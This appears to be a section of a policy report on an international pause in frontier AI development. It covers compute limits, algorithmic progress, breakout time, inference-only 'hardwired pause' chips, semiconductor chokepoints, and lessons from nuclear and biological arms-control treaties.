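Barnett (2025) found in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of recent methods. Of the 36 methods in the study, nine took almost no calculation to test, though some of these still needed many chips at once. For the others, the compute used in experiments grew 2.5-fold a year. If these trends continue, a typical new method in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s to develop, and a strict limit would slow research more than it would have in the past. Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failures and later tests on large models. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully,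 and might look for methods that suit small models.

A limit might slow progress much more if most gains depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without individual improvements. In small models, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Much of the difference came from methods that help more as training runs get larger. The switch to the transformer alone accounted for 72 percent of the gain at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

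*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the improvements that help equally at every scale at only 2.6-fold over the whole period, or about 9 percent a year. If nothing else improved during a pause, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would take some 50 years. That assumption is very favourable, because someone could invent another method as important as the transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test post-training or better data. Their largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the treaty's limit.

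Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that training compute matters most for the most capable models. In their data on 809 models, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance. Yet the compute that major developers needed for a modest score on a broad test of knowledge fell fiftyfold in about two years. A limit on training may therefore hold back the most capable models for longer than it keeps weaker models expensive to train.

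How long a limit holds also depends on how much research continues. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the total research done to date makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, measured mainly by the cost of running it. Research staff at leading companies have been growing about 2.4-fold a year. In a simple version of this model, a tenfold efficiency gain takes two and a half years at that growth rate. It would take about nine years if the number of researchers stopped growing, and almost 90 if a ban cut research effort to a tenth of its current level, the upper end of Scher's guess in the previous section. The model is far too simple for these figures to be reliable, but they suggest that limits on research could extend a pause more than any plausible change in the compute threshold.

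They also assume that people do the research. Tadepalli modelled what would happen if AI systems did a growing share of it while the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. The efficiency of AI systems was usually the bottleneck, so Tadepalli suggests that governments wanting to slow AI should restrict efficiency gains before capability gains. A pause that stopped training runs but let companies use their chips for automated research would instead restrict capability gains first.

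### Gains that a pretraining limit misses

Many rules use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and an American order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that such rules rest on the assumption that developers improve models mainly by making pretraining larger. Developers now get much of the improvement from later training, especially from training models to reason at length before they answer.

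According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A regulator who looked only at compute would have considered the newer model less important. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models did as well as ordinary models trained with about ten times as much compute. On those tests, a developer who stopped at 10^24 FLOP could get results that once took 10^25.

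Drafters can deal with part of this by counting post-training towards the limit, and the MIRI treaty has a separate limit for further training of older models. Longer reasoning is harder to cover because it happens when someone uses the model. Generating a billion tokens of reasoning with a trillion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a sixty-thousandth of the compute used to train it in the example run. A company could use that much compute on one hard problem without doing any training.

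*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best score developers could get from a given amount of pretraining, using results from about 7,000 versions of models. On four of six tests, limits estimated from older models also held for newer ones, with an error below 2 percent. In mathematical reasoning, the best score for a given amount of pretraining kept rising. A limit on pretraining would therefore restrain some abilities for years and others hardly at all, and a government could not easily tell beforehand how long it would restrain a dangerous one.

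### "The Closing Window"

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett asks what could make it impossible for governments to restrain AI later, even if they all agreed that they should. Barnett, who works at MIRI, assumes a regime like MIRI's draft treaty, which would restrict training and research but let people keep using existing models.

The plan depends on stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on a few. The parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and developers make many copies during training. No country could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that could substantially help to build another such model, so a system that automated AI research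 would count even if it could not harm anyone directly.

Barnett lists 15 developments that would weaken such a regime and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| How hard to undo | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or much longer reasoning; the creation or release of a dangerous model; the release of a model that can keep itself running |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or of new production; training across many small clusters; failed research limits; public dependence on AI; a less orderly balance of power |
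| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Barnett says four of these trends are already under way: chips are spreading through smuggling and legal sales, methods for training across distant sites are improving, companies are trying to automate AI research, and their models are getting closer to being dangerous. Barnett gives no date by which governments must act, because nobody can say how many missing chips would be too many or which model will be the first dangerous one. Governments may learn only afterwards that they waited too long.

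This is a good reason to prepare early, but a government cannot use it to work out whether it has one year or ten, and the same argument would have applied in 2023. Barnett's paper recommends tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing monitors, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and opening talks between the United States and China. It does not ask for an immediate halt. Most of these measures would be useful even if the window lasted longer than Barnett fears.

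The closest thing to a timetable is a remark that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Whether that is right depends on how fast the compute needed to train a dangerous system falls, and how far below that level the threshold is set. Over six months, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 1.7 if it were falling threefold a year, 3.2 at tenfold and 7.7 at sixtyfold. A threshold set a hundred times below the dangerous level would still be low enough after six months at any of these rates, but one set just below that level might be too high before then, even at the slowest rate.

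### Breakout time

That margin can also be measured in time. In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb if it broke its commitments. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep this at a year or more. For AI, it would be the time a violator needed to get from the permitted level to a dangerous capability. A pause is reasonably safe if other countries can discover the violation and stop it within that time.

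Effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, gives a rough way to estimate the breakout time. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the whole industry's effective compute grows about tenfold a year through better chips, more spending and better algorithms. A secret project's effective compute would probably grow more slowly, unless AI systems did much of the research. The table shows the breakout time for different gaps and growth rates.

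| Gap between permitted and dangerous levels | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year | Thirtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000× | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 100× | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 10× | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 8 months |

Raising the permitted level shortens breakout time by leaving a smaller gap, and it could also increase a violator's speed by providing better models for research. If governments let the gap shrink from 1,000-fold to 100-fold, and the stronger models raised a violator's speed from tenfold to thirtyfold a year, breakout time would fall from three years to less than a year and a half. Uranium enrichment doesn't speed up in this way, because having half the material for a bomb does not make the other half easier to enrich.

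Governments could lengthen the breakout time again by reducing the number of chips that anyone may hold without supervision. Lowering the permitted level would be much harder, because they would have to delete models and, as Barnett points out, could not prove that every copy was gone. If someone leaked a method that made training ten times as efficient, every potential violator's breakout time would shorten at once. These risks are a reason to start with a wide gap between the permitted level and the dangerous one. But nobody knows how much effective compute a dangerous capability requires, so any official breakout time would be a guess about both how much more a violator would need and how quickly it could get it.

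### Would progress jump when a pause ended?

Some opponents argue that a temporary pause would only postpone progress, because companies could train on much faster supercomputers once it ended. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. If available compute grew 2.5-fold a year, roughly the rate implied by the nine-month doubling time of leading supercomputers, there would be 6.25 times as much after a two-year pause.

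That would not by itself put AI ahead of where it would have been without a pause. If algorithms normally improved threefold a year as well, effective compute would have grown 56-fold over the same two years. With algorithms frozen, companies would resume at 6.25 times the old level, about a ninth of the trend level. They would return to the trend almost immediately only if algorithmic research had also continued during the pause. The greater danger is that the first model after the pause might be much more capable than the last one before it, leaving little time to test models of intermediate capability.

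In 2023 AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for pauses followed by rapid growth. The best match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose rapidly for two years without quite reaching the old trend. Optical cables and particle accelerators also had pauses followed by rapid growth, but technical difficulties caused those pauses, not outside restrictions. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that production had suddenly become cheaper.

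AI Impacts concludes that progress after a pause would be more likely to resume at a similar or slower rate than at a faster one. Its reasons are that temporary bans tend to last, investors and students move to other fields, and suppliers have less reason to improve a product when a major customer stops buying.

The evidence is weaker than the number of graphs suggests. A technology tests the idea only if something outside it stopped its progress while an important input kept improving, which seems to be rare. A reader of the article also objected that progress is usually limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper. The argument about demand also depends on the type of pause. If companies could still run existing models for customers, as under the MIRI treaty, they would have good reason to keep buying chips.

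How dangerous an overhang would be depends on how much risk faster progress adds. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that pauses for a year at the start. The company adds 0.03 to its accumulated risk while it waits, but later avoids 0.20 because the extra compute takes it through the more dangerous stages faster. A pause that starts in about month 13 or later does more harm than good, because the company is waiting with a riskier model. The benefit of an early pause depends on the assumption that moving twice as fast only doubles the danger per month from each new advance. People who worry about an overhang believe it would more than double the danger, because safety researchers would have no time to react. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also models pauses with growing compute, but its results are illustrations, not forecasts, because its 40 percent target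 for catastrophic risk comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement.

Governments could reduce the overhang by raising the training limit in steps instead of lifting it all at once, though companies with idle chips would press them to move faster. They could also limit chip production during the pause. If that held the growth of computing power to 1.3-fold a year, about the rate at which chips improve at the same price, companies would have only 1.7 times as much computing power after two years.

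## Stopping the supply of training chips

Besides reducing an overhang, limiting chip production would leave a violator with fewer chips to misuse and inspectors with fewer to find. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper describing a "hardwired pause" based on such limits. For about ten years, the only AI chips factories made would be ones that cannot practically train a new frontier model. Companies would use these chips to run existing models.

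### What the hardwired pause would do

Three Berkeley professors in the group, the economist Eichengreen, the statistician Fithian and the philosopher Holliday, summarised the plan in an op-ed, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (2026), which Mint carried in English. Under the plan, governments would first stop production of chips that can train models, such as those Nvidia sells for large data centres. Factories would switch to inference-only chips, which run approved models quickly. Once there were enough of these, owners would retire their old chips. Until then, inspectors would have to register the old chips and check that nobody was training on them.

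The MIRI treaty would let factories keep making training chips as long as inspectors tracked each one, so the number of chips a government could seize would keep growing. Under a hardwired pause that number would shrink, and a country that left the agreement after several years would own data centres full of chips that couldn't be used for training. It would have to rebuild its stock of training chips before it could race to train frontier models.

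But the other countries would have to rebuild theirs too, which weakens the threat to resume training that Eichengreen and his co-authors rely on to deter cheating. This matters little if the violator also starts from nothing, but a great deal if it has kept a secret stock.

The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other has paused. In an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (2026), Fithian said that suppliers could slow a superpower that refused, but that imposing a pause would be much harder than agreeing on one.

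### Building a model into a chip

Inference needs only a forward step, in which the chip runs the model to get predictions. Training also needs a backward step to work out how each parameter should change, and then the chip must write the new parameters to memory. Training also takes much more memory. A common method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, including the corrections and running averages of earlier corrections, while inference needs two bytes or less per parameter.

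The surest way to prevent training on a chip is to make its parameters impossible to change. The Toronto start-up Taalas has done this with its HC1 chip, which holds Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model of eight billion parameters. According to AI Central's *Hardwired* (2026), the factory etches the parameters into read-only memory, and a single transistor both stores four bits and does the multiplication that uses them. Because the chip doesn't fetch parameters from separate memory, it produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. It draws about 200 watts. At the same density, a trillion-parameter model would need about 125 of these chips, which would fit in 13 ordinary servers.

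*Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes more radical designs. One, proposed by other researchers, would store the parameters in the layout of a chip's metal wiring, and its designers predict that it would use about a thousandth of the energy of today's chips. Wright's team goes further and proposes a block of patterned glass that would perform the whole calculation as light passes through it. Both designs are proposals, unlike the HC1, which is a working chip. Wright and colleagues also point out that fixing the parameters removes only part of the work of inference, because the chip still has to store and move the intermediate results of each conversation.

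Even the HC1 allows some training, because it has a little rewritable memory for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that adjust the model's behaviour. A developer could train an adapter on another machine and load it onto the chip. They could also make random changes to an adapter and keep those that improved the answers, which requires only inference. Neither method would turn the HC1's model, Llama 3.1 8B, into a frontier model. But if the chip held a much stronger model, a good adapter might bring out abilities that the regulators had not seen when they approved it.

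Removing the rewritable memory would close this gap but create a safety problem. Correcting a model burned into a chip requires making a new chip, according to *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea* (2026), in the Finnish trade publication ETN. If users got an approved model to help with cyberattacks, the operator could add filters around it or switch it off, but could not retrain it. Regulators would therefore have to be very sure a model was safe before approving it for years of use.

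### Inference chips that can still run different models

A chip can also specialise in inference while loading its parameters from ordinary memory, so that its owner can change the model. Several companies sell such chips, but most of them would not be enough for a hardwired pause. The backward step of training is largely the same kind of multiplication as the forward step, so a chip that can multiply any numbers its owner supplies can usually do both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites someone who used Amazon's Inferentia chip for training without much trouble. The paper says that some existing chips may be too inflexible to train with, but that designers would generally have to make future chips bad at training on purpose. It rates designing chips this way as moderately feasible and one to four years away.

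The industry is not moving in that direction by itself. In inference, a chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of calculation, and then generates the answer one token at a time, which depends mainly on fast memory. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* (2026) describes how Nvidia, AMD and others now use different hardware for each phase. Nvidia paid $20 billion for the inference business of the start-up Groq, whose chips generate the answers, but it still uses its own training-capable chips to process the prompts. Under a hardwired pause, someone would have to design a replacement for those chips.

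New suppliers are some way from selling in volume. FrenchWeb's *OLIX, FRACTILE, ETCHED* (2026) reported that three start-ups had together raised more than $1.5 billion for inference chips. None of them set out to prevent training. Etched was testing its first chips and claimed over $1 billion in orders, while Olix had not finished its design and planned to deliver in 2027.

A production stop would therefore probably begin before there were enough replacements. AI chips were already scarce in 2026, and CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) says new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Governments could accept a shortage, or they could let factories keep making training chips until the new designs were ready, which would add to the stock that governments meant to retire. Chips like the HC1 would ease the problem because they don't need the advanced packaging and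 special memory that other AI chips require.

A pause would make model-specific chips a better investment. Developers now replace frontier models about once a year, so owners of these chips risk getting stuck with an outdated model. If preparing a chip for a new model costs $100 million, customers have to cover the whole sum in one year if the model lasts a year, but only $10 million a year if it lasts ten. Wright and colleagues think fixed hardware could make sense even with a new model every year, so a pause may not be essential to the business. But a pause would remove the biggest risk and give chip companies a financial interest in keeping it in place.

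### The chokepoints

Cutting off the supply looks feasible because so few companies can make advanced chips. The most important machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, with mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. Shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. The campaign group PauseAI says in *Building the Pause Button* that each machine costs $200 million and that the machines already have remote kill switches, mostly in case China invades Taiwan.

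| Stage | Who supplies it | What stopping it would do |
|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz, refined rare earths | A few places or countries | Hurt many other industries as well |
| Silicon wafers | Mainly Shin-Etsu, Sumco and Siltronic | Stop all kinds of chips |
| EUV mirrors | Zeiss | Stop new EUV machines |
| EUV machines | ASML | Prevent new advanced factories, but leave existing ones running |
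| Chip fabrication | Mainly TSMC of Taiwan | Stop new AI chips almost at once |

Cutting off wafers or raw materials would disrupt the production of phones and cars as well as AI, and stopping the sale of EUV machines would take years to have much effect. A hardwired pause would therefore depend mainly on controlling fabrication. Inspectors would have to verify that factories still producing phone processors and inference chips made no training chips on the same equipment. They could check the masks (the stencils that determine a chip's circuits) and take apart a sample of finished chips to compare them with the approved design. This is demanding work, but there are only a few such factories, and they would be hard to hide.

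Governments would also have to define "training-capable". Almost any processor, including the graphics card in a gaming computer, can train a small model, so the rule would need a performance limit. Companies could get around a high limit by linking large numbers of permitted chips, but a low limit would cover some consumer electronics.

China is the exception to the chokepoints. Fithian says it can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that American rules would let Chinese buyers purchase almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would produce in 2026. Chinese factories would therefore produce under half a million such chips that year. That is far fewer than Nvidia makes, but a frontier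 training run needs only about 100,000. Foreign suppliers could make it hard for China to expand production, but they could not stop it from training frontier models, so the pause would need inspectors in Chinese factories as much as in Taiwanese ones.

### Could it last ten years?

Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. The op-ed argues that going significantly beyond that model would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. An evader would have to commandeer the chips and convince the world throughout that they were doing something else, such as profitable inference. Eichengreen and colleagues conclude that the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

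The 100,000 chips that Astra needed are about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's data. A census that found 99 percent of those 20.2 million would miss twice as many as Astra needed, though probably not all in one place. Fithian expects very few gaps, because companies that buy expensive computers report them to the tax authorities to claim deductions. That is a good argument about American companies, but it does not apply to smuggled chips, of which China may have the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, or to clusters that a government buys for itself.

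The missing chips become more dangerous every year because training becomes more efficient. The table assumes that a dangerous model would need ten times Astra's training compute, or about five million chip-months, and that a violator wants to finish training it within a year.

| Hidden chips | Time the run would take now | Wait if compute needs fall 3× a year | Wait if they fall 10× a year | Fastest yearly fall that a ten-year pause could withstand |
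|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 years | 1.3 years | 7 months | 1.15× |
| 10,000 | 42 years | 3.4 years | 1.6 years | 1.45× |
| 1,000 | 417 years | 5.5 years | 2.6 years | 1.8× |

If AI research kept progressing at the rates of recent years, even 1,000 hidden chips would be enough to end a pause within a decade. A ten-year pause is more plausible if a shortage of chips for experiments slows research. Hidden chips would also wear out, with no legal source of replacements. If a tenth failed each year, about a third would be left after ten years. But the op-ed lists only controls on hardware. Researchers could keep looking for better methods, and they could use the new inference chips to run AI systems that helped them. Holliday is right that AI systems could not train their successors on such chips, but they could still discover how to train one with far less hardware. A ten-year pause would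 probably need restrictions on research like those in the MIRI treaty, unless the dangerous level of compute is much more than ten times Astra's.

Retiring the old chips would reduce the danger from declared clusters, but owners would resist doing it quickly. Buying 20 million chips new would cost more than $600 billion at the 2025 price of an H100, about $31,000. Waiting until the chips were due for replacement would cost much less, but inspectors would have to supervise them for years, using methods still under development.

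The op-ed also warns that approved developers could become privileged monopolists. No newcomer could train a rival model, and customers with model-specific chips could not switch without buying new hardware. Regulators could cap prices or make the developers license their models to several chip makers. Either would be easier to arrange before the pause, while the developers still had competitors.

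In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (2026), Lui cautions against putting most technical and political effort into proving that chips run only inference. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is harder, but it would allow some training to continue. A hardwired pause would be especially hard to reverse, because governments that later wanted to permit safe training would have few chips left for it. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest keeping some training chips in internationally governed research sites, where scientists could use them openly.

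### The call for a general hardware moratorium

Earlier in 2026, the technology executive Itay Knaan Harpaz proposed a simpler measure in *We need a hardware moratorium now*. The proposal would halt the production and sale of all new AI chips for training clusters, enforced through export controls on EUV machines and agreements with chip factories. Knaan Harpaz argues mainly that safety rules for leading companies achieve little if freely available models catch up within a year or so, and that governments can find a chip factory much more easily than a data centre.

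The moratorium could start sooner than a hardwired pause because it needs no new kind of chip, but it would cost more. Ordinary data-centre chips do both training and inference, so cutting off their supply would stop companies from adding capacity to serve new users. Scientists would also lose a source of chips for weather models and medical imaging. Knaan Harpaz expects losses in the trillions of dollars and considers them worth accepting. A hardwired pause would avoid much of this damage once inference-only chips were available, so governments might find it easier to sustain for years.

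The moratorium's greater weakness is that existing chips could still be used for training. Knaan Harpaz acknowledges this and argues that the moratorium would at least prevent the next generation of training runs. But clusters of 100,000 chips are already running, so companies could keep training models as large as Astra and use better methods to improve them. The moratorium would slow progress, but would stop it only if governments also inspected existing data centres. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* (2026) instead proposes taking apart the supply chain itself, partly because it will become harder to rule out that someone is building a dangerous system with leftover chips.

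Knaan Harpaz thinks China might accept a freeze because a country that is behind gains if the gap stops growing. But it would also prevent China from catching up. Under a hardwired pause, Chinese companies might have to build their weaker models into chips and use them for ten years, while American companies used stronger ones. China would have more reason to agree if the treaty also gave it access to the best approved models, but American companies would then have to share their most valuable products with their main rivals.

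## What earlier moratoria and arms treaties show

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered to hand the technology over to an international authority, on terms that would have kept the United States ahead of the Soviet Union until the last stage of the plan. The Soviet Union refused. Nobody has tried an international pause on AI training, so cases like this one are the closest precedents.

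| Case | What it stopped | Who agreed | How anyone checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Nothing | Nobody | An international owner and inspectors (proposed) | The Soviet Union blocked it |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Nuclear tests | United States, Britain, Soviet Union | Each country's own instruments | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, since 1970 | The spread of nuclear weapons | Nearly every country; five members keep their weapons | International inspectors | Still in force |
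| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Some gene-splicing experiments | Biologists | Peer pressure | Safety rules replaced it |
| Biological Weapons Convention, since 1975 | Biological weapons | 188 countries | No inspections | Still in force, though the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| INF Treaty, 1988–2019 | Intermediate-range missiles | United States, Soviet Union | Inspectors and satellites | The United States left after accusing Russia of cheating |
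| Gain-of-function pause, 2014–17 | Federal money for some virus experiments | US government alone | Grant conditions | Case-by-case review replaced it |

### The Baruch Plan

The American offer began as a report that J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote for the State Department. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the report proposed a United Nations authority that would own all the raw material for bombs and run every mine and plant with a military use, because the consultants did not think inspections would be enough. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. Countries could run their own power stations on "denatured" fuel, which nobody could turn into a bomb.

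Experts once believed that nuclear fuel could be denatured so that it would power reactors but not bombs, which turned out to be impossible. The hardwired pause relies on a similar idea, a chip that can run models but cannot practically train them. Governments would be wise to have skilled engineers try to train models on such chips before a treaty depends on them.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. The Soviet Union would have to let outsiders survey its resources before the United States gave up its bombs. No country could veto action on atomic matters, and violators would face swift punishment, possibly an atomic attack. Under the Soviet counter-proposal, countries would first destroy all their bombs, within three months. They would keep the veto and punish violations under their own laws. In December 1946 ten countries voted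 for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The commission running the talks lasted until 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957, as Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) recounts.

Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several obstacles would have been enough to defeat the Baruch Plan. Stalin wanted his own bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials valued their monopoly and expected it to last for years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

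Two of the obstacles would come up again in an AI agreement. One is that any staged plan requires one side to give something up first. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining cards were the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. China's stock of AI chips, which outsiders can estimate only very roughly, is a similar bargaining card. The MIRI treaty handles this better than Baruch's plan did, because both countries would have to register their clusters within the same 120 days. The other obstacle, which is harder to remove, is that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival.

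The veto may have mattered less than Baruch thought. His critics pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they liked, including by war. By the same reasoning, the vetoes in the MIRI treaty would do little to protect a country that had openly broken it. The vetoes would still matter for surprise inspections, which have to take place before anyone is sure of a violation.

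Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences between nuclear weapons and AI, most of which make AI harder to control. Private companies lead AI development, the technology is already in use throughout the economy, and no event like Hiroshima has shown the public what it could do. More bombs add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, but there is no known point at which better AI stops being useful. On the other hand, today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and their interests are less opposed.

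### A halt without inspectors

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. They still had no agreement when John F. Kennedy became president in 1961, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Each country relied on its own instruments, which easily detected explosions in the atmosphere but could miss small ones underground.

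The halt lasted nearly three years, even though the rivals had no treaty. On 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union began a large series of tests. The United States resumed testing underground in Nevada within about two weeks, but didn't start a new series in the Pacific until April 1962. In October 1961, the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, more than three times as powerful as the 15-megaton American test mentioned in ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections.

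When a pause relies on the threat to resume, the side that breaks it has an advantage because it can prepare and choose the date. Everyone knew at once when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, yet the full American response took more than seven months. An AI developer planning to break a pause could likewise have its data, code and chips ready on the first day.

Accounts differ on how much pressure came from the people who built the weapons. The Japan Times (2011) called the nuclear testing moratorium fragile from the beginning and blamed the weapons establishments. Burr and Montford (2003) also write that pressure for testing on both sides ended it. But in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, Moore found that neither the military nor atomic scientists lobbied strongly in Britain. British reluctance made little difference once the two larger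 powers were testing again. The moratorium also did not bind France, which tested its first bomb in February 1960.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could not agree on how to check for underground tests, so the treaty left those out, and they continued testing underground for decades. An AI agreement might similarly ban the enormous training runs that inspectors can find and permit smaller runs and research. But even the enormous runs would be harder to detect than an atmospheric test, because satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its chips are computing.

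### A ban that the Soviet Union secretly broke

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) write in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the treaty does not provide for verification, partly because weapons programmes are difficult to identify. They consider it a remarkable achievement and note that there is no documented case of one country attacking another with a biological agent in the 50 years since it took effect.

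The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention but kept developing biological weapons. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian drug and vaccine institutes, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

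The Soviet case is strong evidence against an AI pause without inspectors. It should also lower expectations of whistleblowers, on whom several verification plans depend. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, yet about 15 years passed before one of them revealed its scale to the West, and a secret AI project could be far smaller. Rewards and offers of asylum might bring informants forward sooner, but the Soviet Union controlled foreign travel and contacts so tightly that few of its workers could have taken them up.

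Without inspections, countries that complied also had no way to prove it. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had been sure the Americans were cheating too.

A frontier training run is much easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory because it needs so many chips and so much electricity. But if better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed, training runs will become harder to find.

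### What inspectors achieved

In 1972 the Soviet Union would accept only satellite monitoring of its missiles, because it regarded inspectors as spies. By 1987 it had agreed to admit inspectors under the INF Treaty, which banned missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), each side told the other where its missiles were, and inspectors went to count and measure them. They visited only declared sites, while satellites and presumably spies looked for hidden missiles.

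Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, but discovering the violation did not save the treaty. Similar inspections did not preserve New START, which covered long-range weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and New START expired in February 2026.

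The IAEA runs a more elaborate verification system for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and their plants keep accounts of it. Inspectors compare these accounts with their own measurements and use cameras to watch the plants between visits. They visit every one, three or 12 months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a bomb. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for at least a 90 percent chance of detecting that enough for one weapon has gone missing. In 2022 it spent about $150 million on verification, roughly the price of 5,000 H100 chips.

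Such a schedule would be far too slow for large AI data centres, which could pass the MIRI treaty's training limit within hours.

As far as Baker could establish, no country has tried to divert a significant amount of material from a plant under full IAEA inspection. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead, and the inspectors did not notice. Iraq came close to making a bomb. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors much wider access to suspected sites. Many countries have not adopted it, and the agency still relies on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look. Even so, no country has acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because North Korea withdrew before it acquired them.

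Inspectors can report a violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the UN Security Council, but the treaty specifies no penalties. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. MIRI's proposed AI treaty would permit attacks as a last resort. An attack on a data centre could similarly lead a country to expel inspectors just when other countries most needed to know what it was doing.

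Baker is cautiously optimistic about applying this experience to AI chips. Chip production is more concentrated than the supply of uranium, and the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their nuclear bases, which were at least as sensitive as data centres. Baker argues that, with the right preparations, checking chips would be no harder than some problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. The most important preparations are secure ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a limited inspection system that countries could expand later. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, but this took decades. The Additional Protocol came 40 years after the founding of the IAEA, and AI companies may not give governments that long.

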